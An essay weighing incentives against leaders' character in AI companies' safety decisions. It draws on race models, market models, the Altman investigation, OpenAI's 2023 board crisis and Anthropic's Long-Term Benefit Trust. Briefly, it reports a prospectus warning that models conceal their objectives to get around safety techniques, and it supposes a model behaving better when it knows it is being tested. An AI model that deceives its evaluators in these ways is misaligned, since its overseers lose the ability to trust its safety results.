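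Most people who want kinder leaders want them to care about the public rather than rival companies. Suppose that going fast also harms outsiders by 10 points. A leader who cares nothing for the rival but gives the public's losses more than a tenth of the weight of her own will go slow, since speed gains her only 1 point. This assumes that her restraint prevents the harm. If the rival would cause most of it anyway, she would have to care much more about the public to give up that point. Whether a decent leader would slow down therefore depends heavily on whether her company's restraint would make the world any safer.

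Her choice also depends on her beliefs about the risk. If she thinks a race carries a 30% chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's payoff, going fast against a slow rival is worth 2.8 to her instead of 4. She now prefers to go slow if the rival does too. If the rival goes fast, she still does better by going fast, because she faces the disaster either way. Two leaders with these beliefs would both go slow if each were sure the other would, even if neither became more generous. The tools to verify a slowdown that the petition requests would therefore help them.

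Even selfish leaders can cooperate when the race is repeated. AI companies release models repeatedly, so each can go slow as long as the other does and go fast for good once the other cheats. With the original payoffs, cheating gains 1 point in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so it is not worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and the race does not end with one of them permanently ahead. Leaders who expect automated AI research to give the winner a decisive lead will expect few further rounds.

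### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed a race of that last kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build transformative AI, and only the first to succeed matters. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

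A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The number e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1, a rival building a safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leading team is ahead by 0.3. With full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level it can choose and still win is 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the team behind could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20% chance of its own safe AI to a rival's success, which is worth nothing to it. If e is 0.5, the leading team can choose 0.6, because the team behind would rather let it win than overtake it with a safety level below 0.3. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided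 by e, up to a maximum of 1.

In a race between two teams, the probability of disaster, averaged over the possible leads, is e/μ − e²/(3μ²) when e is no greater than μ.

| | Precautions matter as much as skill (μ = 1) | Skill matters more (μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 42% | 12% |
| Full enmity (e = 1) | 67% | 23% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also increase the risk. Under the same conditions, two teams that know nothing about either side's capability, including their own, face a 50% risk, compared with 67% when they know both. This is because a team that knows it is narrowly behind knows exactly how much caution it must give up to get ahead.

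People usually cite this model in support of the incentive explanation, and the number of teams and the value of cutting corners are features of the situation. Enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival winning, is partly an incentive too, since any chief executive's shares would lose value if a rival won. But it also depends on the leader. One who sees a rival's safe AI as nearly as good as her own will take more precautions, and if nobody minds losing, the risk in the model falls to zero.

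The assumptions limit how well the model applies to real companies. Unlike the teams in the race, AI companies earn money from second place, release many models and learn from one another's accidents. They can also be sued, regulated or abandoned by customers. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that everyone judges the danger correctly, although AI leaders disagree about it widely. The percentages therefore can't be used as forecasts. Most importantly, the model assumes that safety always slows development, which defenders of the market reject.

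### The claim that markets reward safety

Mark Zuckerberg made the opposing case in a social media post on September 15, 2026. He argued that people won't use AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", meaning that the models do what people intend. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he gave Meta's own agent, Muse, as an example. He said Meta had delayed its release over safety and security concerns, without first calling on others to do the same, because this was right "for people and for us". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar view the same day. He called the choice between speed and safety false and said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe but otherwise move as fast as it can.

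The Muse delay is evidence that companies can show some restraint despite competition. OpenAI also paused model training after the Hugging Face breach. Zuckerberg and Huang have their own interests, since Meta would rather avoid new rules and Nvidia sells chips to the competing companies. Meta's own chief AI scientist had signed the July petition.

The argument works best when the customer suffers the harm and can see it. Users will soon abandon an agent that empties their bank accounts. But an agent that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is doing what its user asks, and the victims are not Meta's customers. Customers also can't punish a fault they can't detect. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives,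 which may make their alignment harder to measure.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when profit alone leads companies to spend on safety. In the model, an AI provider sells access to its system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to serve customers. The chatbots cut the agencies' operating costs but sometimes cause an accident, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear all the resulting losses, whether in reputation or penalties, and the provider bears none directly.

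The provider decides how much to invest in safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add training of their own before they compete for customers. Each agency's cost is

c = a + b/Nᵝ,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of having little safety training, and N is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as data are added. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents.

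An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That gain is a reason to invest, but from the point of view of all the agencies together, much of it only moves profit from one to another. Competing agencies therefore invest more than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit. Where they do their own training, the ratio between the two levels for m agencies is

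[(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β)),

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, they use 53% more safety data than they would if they coordinated.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make a market safer. More agencies also means less profit for each, so each has less to gain from lower costs. With the same γ and β, an agency with four rivals invests about 17% less than one with a single rival. The 53% figure compares competition with coordination among a fixed number of companies, and its benchmark is the companies' profit, not the amount of safety the public needs.

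The provider may invest too little even to serve the industry's own interests. Suppose that extra training would cost it $8 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for it. But if each negotiates separately and keeps half of its saving, the provider would collect only $5 million in higher fees, so it wouldn't do the training. Tsoy also finds that the provider has more reason to invest if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging for use leads clients to use the model less.

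Tsoy's model therefore gives Zuckerberg's argument some support for everyday faults that embarrass a business customer, but it does not cover his dispute with Amodei. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the main analysis has only one provider, so AI companies cannot race each other. An accident affects investment only through what it costs the agencies. Harm to someone whose computer is attacked with the help of an AI model, or who loses money to a scam written with one, counts only if an agency loses business or pays a penalty as a result. The main measure of welfare also doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to the agencies' own customers, although Tsoy considers it in an extension.

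For the largest harms, even a strict liability law might not restore the incentive. Nolan quotes the prospectus's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $2 trillion causes $20 trillion of damage, nine tenths of the loss falls on other people, whatever a court decides. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

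### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics of the AI companies think that competition determines how these companies handle safety, regardless of who leads them. Staying at the frontier takes huge amounts of computing power, they argue, and only investors and large technology companies can pay for it. These backers won't spend billions on a model that a company might refuse to release for altruistic reasons, so even a cautious company must act as though it wanted maximum profit, or its backers will fund a rival. On this view, a leader may sincerely care about safety, but she keeps her position only as long as acting on that concern doesn't cost much money.

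These critics accept that profit and safety often go together, since customers want reliable products, but they expect the two to conflict when outside rules would limit what a company can sell. They therefore have little confidence in unusual company structures or in voluntary safety policies, which a company can abandon when they become expensive. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, have also argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives.

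A published reply to this argument disputes how tight the competition is. Established companies often have enough of a lead, or enough money, to make choices that don't maximize profit. Accidents are also expensive, and a company that breaks a public promise can lose staff and customers. The reply also argues that competition eliminates only practices that put a company at a disadvantage. If the leaders and key researchers at every leading company worry about catastrophe, and every company gives up some profit as a result, none falls behind the others.

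Investors' behaviour supports part of this reply. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its first pages that the company is a public benefit corporation, so buyers know it may forgo some profit. Investors already knew this when they put in $65 billion in May 2026. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, as one would expect from a company trying to reassure shareholders.

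Anthropic has also kept growing after at least one costly refusal. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company declined to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Companies that grow this quickly can afford to turn down some business, and competition alone doesn't determine which business they turn down. But refusing one customer costs much less than holding back a new model from all of them, and Anthropic says it will slow its research only together with its rivals.

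## The view that leaders' character drives decisions

People who explain safety decisions by leaders' character accept that markets limit what companies can do. But they think those limits are wide at the biggest AI and platform companies, and that very few people choose within them. When a company can afford to turn down some business, for example, someone has to decide what to turn down.

### Power, wealth and missing rules

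At most companies, a manager who gave up a tenth of the revenue to protect strangers would soon lose their job. Zuckerberg and Musk could make that choice and keep theirs because they control enough shareholder votes.

These leaders also have little personal need for more money. Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future* gives an estimate of $3.3 billion for Altman's fortune. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But Altman's entire fortune would have covered about five weeks of OpenAI's spending in 2025, so he still needs investors to fund the company.

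Leaders also make many choices that no rule settles. Bridge engineers work to a code that fixes the margin of safety, but recent laws in California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to have safety plans while leaving much of the content to the companies. Leaders largely decide how many weeks of testing are enough and how much computing power the safety researchers get. Often it is also unclear which choice would be more profitable. If one forecast shows that a delay will cost $2 billion and another that it will prevent a scandal costing $3 billion, the leader has to decide which to believe.

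### How experience shapes what executives notice

The management researchers Hambrick and Mason (1984) argued in *Upper Echelons* that a company's choices partly reflect the experience and values of its top managers. In their theory, executives face far more information than anyone can absorb, and their experience and values limit where they look, then affect what they notice there, and then how they interpret it. They choose based on that interpretation, and their values also affect how they rank the options.

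Suppose testers report that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. A chief executive who has worried about AI catastrophe for years may conclude that she can't trust any of the safety results. Another, who has spent his career funding start-ups, may see a fault to fix in the next version. They could differ in this way even if they cared equally about the public and answered to the same investors.

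Researchers can rarely give chief executives personality tests, so Hambrick and Mason proposed studying things outsiders can observe, such as age, education and career. They predicted, for example, that companies with younger managers would take more risks. But a leader's background is only a rough guide to what they believe. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, both trained as scientists, yet they disagreed for years about whether simply building larger models would work.

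A link between leaders' backgrounds and companies' choices may also have another cause. A board that has already decided to expand quickly may hire a risk-taker, in which case the board's plan explains both the hire and the risks the company takes. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later argued that executives' traits affect a company only to the extent that the executives have discretion.

### The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman

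On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They interviewed more than 100 people and drew on internal documents. These included about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel records that Sutskever had compiled for OpenAI's board, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Farrow and Marantz also used notes by Amodei, who was OpenAI's head of research before he left to co-found Anthropic.

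One of Sutskever's documents lists "Lying" as its first item. The memos allege that Altman offered the same job to two people, gave contradictory accounts of who should appear on a livestream and misled colleagues about safety requirements. Farrow and Marantz write that neither man's documents contain a "smoking gun". The case rests on the number of incidents, many of them minor. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman.

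Several allegations concern safety procedures directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI #16*, reprints long extracts from the article, including these:

- *A missed review.* Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and a director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it from an employee.
- *A clause in the Microsoft deal.* OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with another project, and help it, in certain circumstances. Amodei made keeping that promise his first safety demand. He says he then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, and that Altman denied the provision existed. By his account, he read it aloud and finally made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.
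- *Computing power for safety.* In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got 1% to 2%.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better chips for work that made money. An employee who posts as roon replied that alignment remains one of the company's largest research programmes.

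Altman rejects the general charge. A month after the article appeared, he testified in a lawsuit in which Musk sought his removal: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to The Decoder, he had already conceded in a blog post that he had been "conflict-averse" and had mishandled his dispute with the board. In the same post, written after someone threw a firebomb at his house, he called the article "incendiary". NonZero Newsletter points out that many of the people who called him duplicitous did so anonymously.

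Some of this is undisputed. OpenAI made the 20% promise and dissolved the team the following year. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, and the law firm that later investigated produced no written report. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. His testimony shows what he believed but doesn't prove that any particular statement was a lie. He also testified that he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

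Several of the critics have reasons to damage Altman. Amodei and Sutskever now run competing companies, as does Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. But Fortune (2025) describes doubts that Murati and Sutskever expressed in 2023, when both still worked for Altman. Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI also gave him a financial reason to protect its chief executive.

The memos' claims about job offers and livestreams offer some evidence of Altman's character that is independent of his safety decisions. If Altman did mislead colleagues about such things, he was more likely to mislead directors about a missed review.

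Dishonesty wouldn't explain everything, though. Jan Leike, who led the safety team with Sutskever, complained to Murati about the missing computing power, and she told him the commitment had never been realistic. Competition for customers may well explain why the team got so little, but not why OpenAI promised ten times as much. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", so the promise helped OpenAI keep staff, but an honest chief executive under the same pressure could have offered 2% and delivered it.

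Farrow's explanation is only partly about character. He told Katie Couric that his story was about a system in which incentives drive behaviour, and he summed up the board's defeat as "capitalism prevailed". The two explanations can support each other. If a leader tells each audience what it wants to hear, his decisions will follow whichever audience has the most to offer at the time. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, describes such a case. Executives had discussed getting rival governments to bid against one another for OpenAI's technology, but dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, says the plan was not serious. Hedley thinks the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers.

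### *Careless People* and the charge of indifference

Altman's critics accuse him of misleading people, while Sarah Wynn-Williams accuses Meta's leaders of not caring enough about what happened to people. A former New Zealand diplomat, she worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. She took the title of her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), from *The Great Gatsby*, whose narrator uses the phrase for rich people who smash things up and leave others to clean up the mess.

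Wynn-Williams's gravest example is Myanmar. Many people there used Facebook as their main source of news, and hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread on it before and during the army's 2017 campaign of killing and expulsion. She describes pressing for more people who could read Burmese and says her superiors showed little interest. She also alleges that Facebook was ready to help the Chinese government censor users in return for access to the country, and that it helped advertisers reach teenagers who were feeling worthless.

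Meta called the book "a mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about its executives. It said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It also said that its interest in China was never a secret and that it had decided not to go ahead. It denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop her promoting the book, because she had agreed when she left not to disparage the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether her account was true. On Myanmar, Facebook had conceded in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

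On the incentives view, nobody at headquarters had a financial reason to think about Myanmar, because it brought in very little advertising revenue. But protecting people there would also have been cheap. Suppose moderators costing $2 million would prevent $200 million worth of harm. A leader will hire them if she gives other people's losses more than 1% of the weight she gives the company's. If the moderators cost $100 million, that threshold rises to 50%. Many fairly decent executives would refuse to spend $100 million, but a leader who refuses to spend $2 million is "careless", to use Wynn-Williams's word, because she either cares almost nothing for the victims or has never looked closely enough to know about them.

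### Leaders who believe what they say

An honest leader who cares about preventing harm can still cause it by acting on a mistaken belief. The journalist Kevin Roose describes the beliefs of the main AI leaders in *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. According to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), the book shows that these executives have been fighting over the dangers of AGI for a decade or more.

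VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, condenses Roose's portraits of three AI leaders. One of them, Amodei, used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. His hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged the United States to build the bomb because he feared Germany would build it first, then tried to restrain its use. Amodei has compared himself to Szilard, and VandeHei concludes that Amodei builds AI because he expects that more reckless people will build it if he doesn't.

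Roose describes Altman as able to persuade almost anyone of anything and as having complete faith in building ever larger models. Former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, and VandeHei calls his underlying purpose a "mystery". Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to develop AI together and show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. Instead he is in a commercial race he never wanted. This supports the competition view better than the character view, because his unusual preferences have not kept him out of the race.

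The economist Tyler Cowen draws a general conclusion from Roose's book. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Each therefore sincerely believes that the world would be best served if his own company won. Cowen thinks it "too cynical" to put their behaviour down to money, which they already have, though he accepts that their selfish motives point the same way. (Farrow and Marantz report a less flattering version of this, in which Altman told an employee that power motivated him rather than money.)

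Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that American AI companies fear competition, and that their warnings about AI are a convenient way to get relief from one another and protection from China. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Altman, for instance, wrote on his blog in 2015 that superhuman AI might wipe people out simply because it didn't care about them.

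Alexander's evidence shows that the leaders' fear is real, or at least once was. It doesn't show that their confidence in their own companies is equally independent of their interests. Someone who thought the world would be better off if a rival won would probably not have founded an AI company, or would have left by now. We would therefore expect most people in these jobs to have this confidence, whether or not it affects what they do.

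Leaders' beliefs can also drift towards what is profitable. By June 2025 Altman was cheerfully writing that "We’ll all get better stuff", although he acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to control superhuman AI. Mowshowitz thinks Altman stressed the dangers when doing so helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers, and played them down when it no longer did. But he also suspects Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for the business.

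A leader's sincerity isn't necessarily reassuring. A leader who only wants money will stop a harmful practice if the fine exceeds the profit, but one who believes he is saving the world from his rivals may accept both the fine and large risks to other people.

### Whether the rivalry is personal

The leaders' distrust of one another comes partly from their history. According to Amodei's notes, Altman accused him and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup at OpenAI, then denied saying so. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". Altman also testified that Musk had sought control of OpenAI in its early years. When Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to that control after his death, he suggested it might pass to his children.

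Feuds between leaders could make an AI race more dangerous than commercial rivalry alone would. New chief executives at these companies would face the same competition without their predecessors' quarrels. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, meaning how much they mind losing to each other. If commercial rivalry alone produces an enmity of 0.4 and personal distrust adds 0.3, then a team with a lead of 0.3 has a safety level of 0.43 instead of 0.75. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the real ones.

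On the other hand, anyone running a company in such a race would have reason to distrust rivals, even strangers, because the winner may gain enormous power. Character and incentives are also hard to separate over time. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 partly because of their conflict with Altman, and the company they founded is now one of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's next chief executive would have to worry about that competition even if they had no part in the original conflict.

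Cowen would like all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level, so that the market stays competitive. That would ease the fear of one man controlling the technology. In the race model, though, a near-tie is the most dangerous outcome, because the team in front can give up very little of its lead to take precautions.

### The tendency to blame persons

People explain behaviour by character even when they can see that it was forced by circumstances. The psychologist Lee Ross named this the *fundamental attribution error* in 1977. Edward Jones and Victor Harris had demonstrated it ten years earlier in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave American students an essay for or against Fidel Castro's government. Some students were told that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the side had been assigned. The students then estimated the writer's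 real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him).

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Writer had no choice | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the writer had no choice, the side the essay takes is almost no evidence of the writer's opinion, so the difference in the bottom row should have been close to zero. The students allowed for the instruction, but only about half as much as they should have. Someone who reads that a chief executive cut a safety team may make the same mistake, concluding that he doesn't care about safety even though she knows investors were pressing him.

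People are especially prone to credit or blame leaders when results are dramatic. *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), by James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich, describes this tendency. In their experiments, students read a short description of a company whose performance had changed by a small, medium or large amount, then rated how far the leader and other factors had caused the change. The larger the change, the more weight they gave the leader relative to other factors, whether the company had done well or badly. Yet the descriptions of large changes contained no extra evidence about what the leader had done, and a sudden shift in the market could have explained those changes just as well.

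People can easily overestimate how much leaders' character matters at AI companies, because those leaders say the technology could transform the world or end it. Books and magazine profiles make this mistake more tempting, because interviews with a chief executive's former colleagues reveal more about the executive's character than about financial pressures such as the cost of capital.

These experiments count against trusting observers' impressions, but leaders could still have a real effect that observers overestimate. Researchers can test for one without relying on impressions, for example by comparing companies' decisions before and after a change of chief executive. Close colleagues also have better evidence than the students did, who judged a stranger by a single essay. Sutskever could be wrong about Altman, but he had watched him for years in situations with different pressures and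 could notice what stayed the same.

Jones and Harris's students were also right to draw conclusions about the writers who were free to choose a side. A decision therefore reveals more about a chief executive the freer he was to make a different one. Zuckerberg has much more of that freedom than a hired manager does.

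## The view that control of the company decides how much a leader matters

Some researchers argue that ownership, law and the need for money determine how much discretion a leader has, and therefore how much the leader's character matters. They reject the choice between incentives and character.

### Where discretion comes from

Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein set out this idea in *Managerial Discretion* (1987). Organisation theorists were then arguing about whether chief executives matter. Some believed that a company's history and surroundings largely determine what it does, while others believed that executives shape the company through their choices. Hambrick and Finkelstein thought each group was right about some companies.

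In their account, a chief executive can take an action only if the powerful parties around the company will tolerate it, including owners, regulators, large customers and staff who would be hard to replace. A chief executive has more room to act in a growing industry with few rules than in, say, gas distribution. Spare cash adds room, and heavy fixed investment reduces it. The executive's own abilities also matter, because a persuasive executive can do things that a predecessor in the same post could not.

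In an invented example, a cautious leader with full control would spend 20% of the budget on safety, and a bold one would spend 5%. Each spends as close to their preferred share as the other parties allow.

| What others will tolerate | Cautious leader spends | Bold leader spends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 10% | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 3% to 12% | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| 0% to 30% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

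The same two leaders appear in every row, but the choice between them matters over seven times as much in the last row as in the first. Investors will usually set the upper limit on safety spending, and regulators the lower limit. Freeing a leader from investors therefore helps only if that leader wants to spend more on safety. A higher legal minimum changes the behavior of only the bold leader, not the cautious one.

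Finkelstein and Hambrick tested part of the theory in 1990 on 100 companies in computing, chemicals and gas distribution. Top teams that had served together for longer stuck more closely to their existing strategies, and the link was strongest where managers had the most discretion. That supports the theory, but the study measured business strategy, not harm to the public.

### How companies choose the people who lead them

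A leader with wide discretion may still have got the job because of incentives. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that people join organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. Over time the staff come to resemble one another and share the organisation's goals.

Even a mild preference in promotions can have a large effect over several rounds. A company might start with equal numbers of cautious and bold junior managers, and promote 60% of the bold ones and 40% of the cautious ones in each round. After three rounds, 77% of the remaining managers would be bold, and after five rounds 88% would be, although nobody had changed their mind. A reporter who interviewed the top managers would correctly conclude that their boldness explained the company's decisions. But if the board dismissed one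 of them, the replacement would probably be bold as well.

Founders such as Zuckerberg were not promoted into their jobs, but they are still selected, because investors decide which founders to fund and users decide which products survive. Selection can also favour caution, as when Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. But it works only on traits that others can see. No board knows how a candidate would behave if a model turned out to be dangerous a week before its release, so leaders selected in the same way may still differ a lot in that situation.

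### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI is a good test of the theory because its directors had almost complete legal control and tried to use it. Altman, Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit whose directors choose their own successors. In 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but they kept control of it and capped investors' profits. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) interprets the arrangement as obliging the directors only to pursue the mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone.

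On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. (The previous section covers the allegations about his honesty.) The directors told Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, minutes beforehand. Microsoft publicly backed the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, the same day, but it and other investors privately pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company collapse. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

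Two days later the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In response, Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who joined them. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed their letter, and so did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman. On November 22 the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four people who had dismissed him left the board.

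### Why the board lost

Money explains much of this. Many employees owned a stake in OpenAI, and investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much the same work. Microsoft and the staff could therefore put pressure on the board without having a vote on it. A board that threatened the company's value would have met strong resistance no matter who ran the company.

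Money is a weaker explanation for why employees insisted on Altman. They could have protected their shares by rallying behind Murati or another commercially minded chief executive. Instead they demanded Altman's return, and two of his critics joined them. This may be partly because investors thought nobody else could raise as much money. But Altman had also built a loyalty that a replacement could not have inherited, which fits Hambrick and Finkelstein's point that some leaders create their own freedom to act.

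The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Their brief statement about Altman's lack of candour gave staff no reason to side with them. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objects that the company was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. A fuller explanation might have kept more employees on their side, and since Microsoft's first public response was to support Murati, the outcome was probably not inevitable. Still, the company's structure gave the directors the right to dismiss the chief executive but no money of their own, no computers and no hold over the staff. The right to dismiss a leader gives a board little power if the staff and the funding can leave with him.

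Toner and McCauley, who had both lost their board seats, drew on this defeat to argue in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had once hoped that OpenAI's structure would allow it to govern itself, but now called for government regulation. They cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as further evidence.

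Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman came back, rejected this account. A law firm they had commissioned to review the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not been the cause. If that is right, the episode tested whether a board can remove a chief executive it no longer trusts, not whether it can stop a dangerous product. But a board that cannot remove its chief executive will also struggle to block his other decisions, including the release of a dangerous product.

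Toner and McCauley were writing about a dispute they had lost, and they also blamed Altman's conduct, which is an explanation based on character. But their claim is modest because they qualify it with "reliably." One failure at a company designed to resist profit pressure is a good reason not to rely on the design, but it doesn't prove that such boards always lose.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

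In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into an ordinary-looking company in which the non-profit would hold shares but lose control. Fried and Reiter link the plan partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had made new funding conditional on OpenAI ending its profit cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit, would not accept the loss of control, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

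The structure that took effect in October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power. It owns 26% of the company but appoints every director. Holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation can immediately choose their replacements. On safety and security, the company's charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

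Here state officials, who owned no shares, limited what both Altman and his investors could do. It is less certain whether the Foundation will use the powers they preserved. When the structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. Fried and Reiter suppose that OpenAI picked the new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from the old ones. That would be selection applied to the people who are meant to restrain the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

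### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the five trustees' power to choose directors was to grow over time. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and can generally remove them. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they cannot veto a model's release, so they can affect safety decisions only through the directors they choose.

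The trustees have been slow to use even this power. Under the original terms they could elect three of five directors once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and it passed that mark well before 2026. But according to Anthropic's announcement, Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty again by October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust has never publicly removed a director, and no conflict between it and the company's managers is publicly known.

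Outsiders have also had trouble finding out who can overrule the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. They call this "a kind of failsafe". Anthropic didn't say how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

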